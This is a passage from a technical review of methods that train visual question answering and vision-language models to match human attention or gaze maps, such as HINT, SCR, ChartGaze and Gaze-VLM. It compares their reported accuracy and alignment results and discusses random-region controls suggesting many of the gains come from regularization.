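Even if a model attends to the right region, its later layers can fail to use that information and give the most common answer. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) therefore trained the model's sensitivity, meaning how strongly the score for the correct answer responds to small changes in each region. They applied this method, Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), to UpDn, which attends to object boxes, using VQA-HAT maps for about 6 percent of the training questions.

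HINT first gives each box a human importance score:

importance = *E*ᵢₙ / (*E*ᵢₙ + *E*ₒᵤₜ)

*E*ᵢₙ is the average value of the human map inside the box, and *E*ₒᵤₜ is the average outside it. A box that people sharpened three times as much as the rest of the picture scores 0.75, whatever its size. HINT then computes the model's sensitivity to each box from gradients and compares every pair of boxes. If one box has a higher human score but the model is more sensitive to the other, the loss adds the difference between the two sensitivities. HINT also keeps the usual loss for wrong answers.

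The main test was VQA-CP, a version of the VQA data in which the common answers differ between training and testing. For example, the most common answer to "What sport" questions might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test. A model that relies on the common training answers does badly. For comparison, Selvaraju and colleagues applied the same ranking loss to UpDn's attention weights.

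| Model | VQA-CP, all (%) | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQAv2, all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.49 | 45.21 | 11.96 | 42.98 | 62.85 |
| UpDn, attention trained on human maps | 39.37 | 43.02 | 11.89 | 45.00 | 63.24 |
| UpDn with HINT | 46.73 | 67.27 | 10.61 | 45.88 | 63.38 |

HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 7 points, while training the attention weights made no overall difference. To explain this, Selvaraju and colleagues compared attention and gradients with the effect of hiding one box at a time (leave-one-out). The rank correlation was 0.10 for attention and 0.48 for gradients, so gradients better indicated what the answer depended on.

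However, nearly all of HINT's advantage over attention training comes from yes-or-no questions. On the "other" questions, whose answers include colors and objects, attention training gained 2.0 points and HINT gained 2.9. Knowing where to look should matter at least as much for these questions as for yes-or-no questions, so this is a first sign that HINT's gain has another cause.

On new pictures, HINT raised the rank correlation between the model's sensitivity and the human maps from −0.09 to 0.18. Some increase was likely, because HINT trains sensitivity. Selvaraju and colleagues also checked the attention weights, which HINT doesn't train directly, and found that the overlap between the most attended box and a different set of human maps rose from 0.57 to 0.63. FPVG, which tests whether answers change when relevant objects are missing, would have been a more independent check.

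For image captioning, the rank correlation with object masks rose from 0.008 to 0.17, but caption quality barely changed. The CIDEr score rose from 0.90 to 0.92 on a test with unfamiliar combinations of objects and fell from 1.06 to 1.04 on the standard test. Selvaraju and colleagues didn't train a model on random regions for either task.

### Random regions work as well

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran that missing control in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. They trained UpDn with HINT using four kinds of importance scores: the human scores, the same scores reversed (so that irrelevant regions counted most), random scores, and random scores that changed on every pass through the data. They did the same with SCR (Self-Critical Reasoning), a related method that penalizes a model when the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an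 important one. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

| Regions used in training | HINT, VQA-CP (%) | SCR, VQA-CP (%) | HINT, VQAv2 (%) | SCR, VQAv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

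On VQA-CP, the choice of regions makes no difference. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularization, meaning anything in training that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. UpDn answered 84.0 percent of the VQA-CP training questions correctly, while the HINT and SCR versions answered only 70 to 76 percent. The extra loss apparently disrupted what the model had learned about common answers, which were wrong in the test anyway.

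They tested this explanation with a method that uses no regions. It adds a second loss that pushes the score of every possible answer, including the correct one, toward zero. For an answer with a target of 1, the two losses balance at a score of 0.5, so the model can't become very confident. Applying this loss to a fixed 1 percent of the training data raised accuracy on VQA-CP to 48.9 percent, about the same as with HINT and SCR.

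The VQAv2 results also fit this explanation, since the common answers stay the same there and accuracy fell with every method. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small gain on VQAv2, but for that result they also trained on answers to questions without human maps. Shrestha and colleagues also found small gains when they trained on all the questions, but accuracy fell when they used only those with maps.

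With HINT, training on human maps lowered VQAv2 accuracy less than training on random regions did (to 61.3 percent, compared with about 59.5), although SCR showed no such difference. Models trained on human maps were also slightly better at basing their answers on relevant regions. But even with HINT, the region with the most influence on a correct answer was outside the three most relevant regions 70 percent of the time. The large gain on VQA-CP didn't depend on the improvement in grounding.

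The best reply is *VisFIS* (2022), which trained UpDn with annotated regions on CLEVR-XAI, a set of artificial scenes in which researchers know exactly which object a question is about. Accuracy was higher than with the strongest method that used no human annotations, by 1.1 points on ordinary test questions and by 4.7 points on questions from a different distribution than the training data. These improvements did not persist when the researchers substituted random explanations. LXMERT gained 0.9 and 1.3 points on the same tests.

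These findings are compatible with those of Shrestha and colleagues. A model scores higher on VQA-CP when it abandons common answers, which almost any disturbance can make it do. That large effect could hide a small benefit from correct regions. *VisFIS* found the benefit by comparing against a stronger baseline. But regions in CLEVR-XAI are exact, while a VQA-HAT map records one person's choice among several regions that might be enough to answer the question.

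Chen and colleagues used two further kinds of supervision with their AiR framework, which divides a question into steps. AiR-M trains attention toward the regions for each step in order, so a model learns to attend to a table before the apple on it. AiR-C trains a model to distinguish correct attention patterns from incorrect ones. This could in principle teach a model to avoid misleading objects, which a single target map can't do. But people who answered correctly and people who answered wrongly looked at many of the same places, so the contrast in the human data is weak. Chen and colleagues' earlier test with random attention maps used a model that was already trained, so it doesn't show whether training on random maps would help as much as training on the right ones.

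### Training the attention of vision-language models

Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues (2025), in *ChartGaze*, tracked the eyes of 32 students answering yes-or-no questions about charts. They then trained four vision-language models on the answers and the gaze maps together. Each model's attention map is an average over its early layers, all their heads and all the text tokens. The loss is a weighted squared error:

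*L* = (1/*N*) Σ (*G*ᵢ − *A*ᵢ)² / (1.1 − *G*ᵢ)

Here *A* is the attention map, *G* is the gaze map and *N* is the number of pixels. If the gaze map runs from 0 to 1, an error where people looked most counts 11 times as much as the same error where nobody looked.

| Model | Accuracy without gaze (%) | Accuracy with gaze (%) | Pearson correlation without gaze | Pearson correlation with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
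| TinyLLaVA-450M | 62.58 | 63.77 | −0.048 | 0.391 |
| InternVL2-4B | 63.91 | 65.45 | −0.028 | 0.402 |
| InternVL2-8B | 65.36 | 67.92 | −0.017 | 0.417 |
| ChartGemma-3B | 72.49 | 72.67 | 0.092 | 0.436 |

Training greatly increased agreement with gaze but improved accuracy only slightly. The largest accuracy gain, 2.56 points, is about 24 of the 922 test questions. ChartGemma's gain is not statistically significant. The correlation is computed on the same averaged attention map that the loss trains, so it doesn't show whether the models' other attention maps changed.

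Salamatian and colleagues report that better alignment generally went with better accuracy, but some of their results contradict this. Three other losses they tried with TinyLLaVA all raised the correlation with gaze, to between 0.19 and 0.34, yet accuracy was 60.4 to 62.4 percent, no better than training without gaze. Doubling the blur of the gaze maps raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.49 but lowered accuracy from 63.8 to 61.5 percent. They suggest that the wide blur taught the model to attend to large areas, which match a blurry gaze map well but don't separate the relevant bar from its neighbors.

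To test whether InternVL2-8B used the regions people looked at, the researchers masked those regions. Accuracy fell by 8.0 points for the gaze-trained version and by 5.2 points for the version trained without gaze. They conclude that gaze training made the model rely more on these regions. But masking the other regions also lowered the gaze-trained version's accuracy more (4.2 points compared with 2.5), so it was more sensitive to masking anywhere. The blurring results support their conclusion better, because blurring the other regions lowered both versions' accuracy by only about 1 point.

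Gaze training helped most when data was scarce, adding 3.9 points with a quarter of the training set. That would make sense if gaze contains useful information, but regularization also tends to help most with little data. The main experiments don't include a model trained on shuffled gaze, which could help distinguish between these explanations.

Pani and Yang (*Gaze-VLM*, 2025) used gaze data from people wearing cameras during everyday activities. Their models describe what the wearer is doing or will do in the next two seconds. They added an attention block between the image encoder and the language model, and trained its attention weights to match the gaze map by minimizing the KL divergence between them. The models need no gaze data after training.

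Performance rose with gaze training in all five models tested. For OpenFlamingo, the similarity in meaning between its predictions and the reference descriptions rose from 0.653 to 0.751, on a scale where 1 is identical. Similar layers without gaze training reached only 0.670, so the added layers alone don't explain the gain. People who checked 200 descriptions from each version found invented content in 41 from the original and 28 from the gaze-trained one, a difference that could be due to chance.

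Training also improved alignment. The share of the model's ten most attended patches that fell within the area of human gaze rose from 42 to 68 percent. This score again uses attention weights, the kind of quantity the loss trains. It also doesn't penalize a model for missing part of what a person looked at, and the loss penalizes this only slightly. Pani and Yang calculate the divergence as Σ *A*ᵢ log(*A*ᵢ/*G*ᵢ), the reverse of the usual direction in saliency research. If a person divides their gaze equally between a cup and a kettle and the model attends only to the cup, the divergence is just log 2, or about 0.69, whereas in the usual direction it would be infinite.

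Two of Pani and Yang's results make a test with shuffled gaze especially desirable, but they don't report one. When they trained OpenFlamingo on a single gaze point per frame instead of points collected over 200 milliseconds, it scored 0.651, no better than the original model. A fixation lasts about 200 milliseconds, so the two versions should usually mark nearly the same place, and it is hard to see why only the collected points would help so much. In another test, which involved predicting the object a person will use next, gaze estimated by a separate network raised precision from 22.1 to 25.0 percent. The target evidently doesn't have to record where that person looked, and a test with shuffled maps would show how accurate it has to be.

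### Adding gaze to the input

Researchers can also give a model gaze information without training it to match gaze. In *Mind the Gap*, Ryu and Wallraven (2026) had 30 drivers and five vision-language models predict from two-second clips whether a traffic accident was about to happen. The researchers guided the models either with instructions such as "Pay special attention to the vehicle" or by enhancing the parts of the video where people had looked.

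| Clips closest to the event | No guidance (F1) | Instructions (F1) | Gaze-enhanced video (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| GPT-o4-mini | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| InternVL-3 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

People scored 0.88 on these clips. The differences between the columns are mostly smaller than their margins of error, but a sentence with no gaze data helped at least as much overall as showing the models where people had looked.

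Ryu and Wallraven measured alignment separately, using gradients instead of attention weights. They ranked seven kinds of region, such as vehicles, people and sky, by the model's average sensitivity to each, and compared that ranking with one based on human gaze. Neither form of guidance noticeably changed the agreement for InternVL-3, so its performance improved slightly without its sensitivity becoming more like human gaze. The study did not test videos enhanced with shuffled gaze, so the gains from gaze-enhanced video might come from any change to the picture, not the gaze information specifically.

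The object detector in *Eyes on Target* (Lall and Liu, 2025) builds gaze into its attention mechanism by adding a bonus to the attention scores of patches near the viewer's gaze. Lall and Liu rate the detector's attention heads partly by summing their attention on the patches people looked at, which is close to attention correctness. Because the bonus directly raises that sum, a higher rating is not evidence that the model learned to attend as people do.

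### Training the points a model names

Some recent models write out their reasoning and give the coordinates of what each step refers to. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) used human gaze to train a model to produce these coordinates, without directly training its internal attention. They recorded people's gaze in 7,109 trials of answering questions about charts, counting objects or searching pictures. They then used a large model to turn the fixations into written reasoning with coordinates, and trained Qwen3-VL-8B to imitate it.

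They varied how closely the written reasoning had to follow the gaze data. They also tested a shuffled version, in which the fixations came from a different example. After this training, they used reinforcement learning on most versions, rewarding correct answers and proper formatting but not agreement with gaze.

To score alignment, the researchers made a smooth map from the model's points and measured, in bits, how much more weight it gave to people's fixations than a uniform map would. Each bit is a doubling, so a score of 1 means about twice the weight. Predicting one half of the human data from the other gave a score of 1.97.

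| Use of gaze in the written reasoning | Accuracy (%) | Alignment (bits) | Accuracy after reinforcement learning (%) | Alignment after reinforcement learning (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 64.2 | 0.71 | 68.8 | 0.99 |
| Raw fixations with people's spoken thoughts | 50.2 | 0.96 | 63.3 | 1.02 |
| Every fixation | 55.9 | 1.04 | 65.3 | 1.03 |
| Every fixation, shuffled | 55.8 | 0.01 | not tested | not tested |
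| Only fixations, but not all of them | 62.8 | 0.82 | 67.3 | 0.99 |
| Fixations as suggestions | 65.3 | 0.84 | 68.8 | 1.15 |

The shuffled control showed that training on every fixation gave the same accuracy whether or not the fixations belonged to the picture, although only the correct ones made the model's points resemble human gaze. Both versions were more than 8 points less accurate than the one trained without gaze. People look back at things they have forgotten and check things that turn out not to matter, and a model that had to explain every such fixation often repeated itself and got stuck in loops.

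Treating fixations as suggestions worked better, because the large model could then skip some and add points that nobody had looked at. This version was 1.1 points more accurate than the one trained without gaze, but the difference disappeared after reinforcement learning. Sarch and colleagues didn't shuffle the fixations for this version, so the one trained without gaze is the closest control.

The lasting benefit of gaze guidance was more accurate pointing during reasoning. After reinforcement learning, 84.1 percent of the gaze-guided model's points were on or near the thing it was describing, compared with 79.8 percent without gaze. Sarch and colleagues used another AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge the points, and two people who checked 100 of the cases agreed with it 87 to 90 percent of the time. This measure is more informative than the alignment score because a point can be correct even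 if nobody looked there.

Alignment also rose during reinforcement learning, although the reward did not use gaze. It went from 0.84 to 1.15 for the gaze-guided model and from 0.71 to 0.99 for the model never trained on gaze. Learning to answer correctly was enough to move the points the models named closer to where people look. The score uses only those points, so the models' internal attention may have changed differently or not at all.
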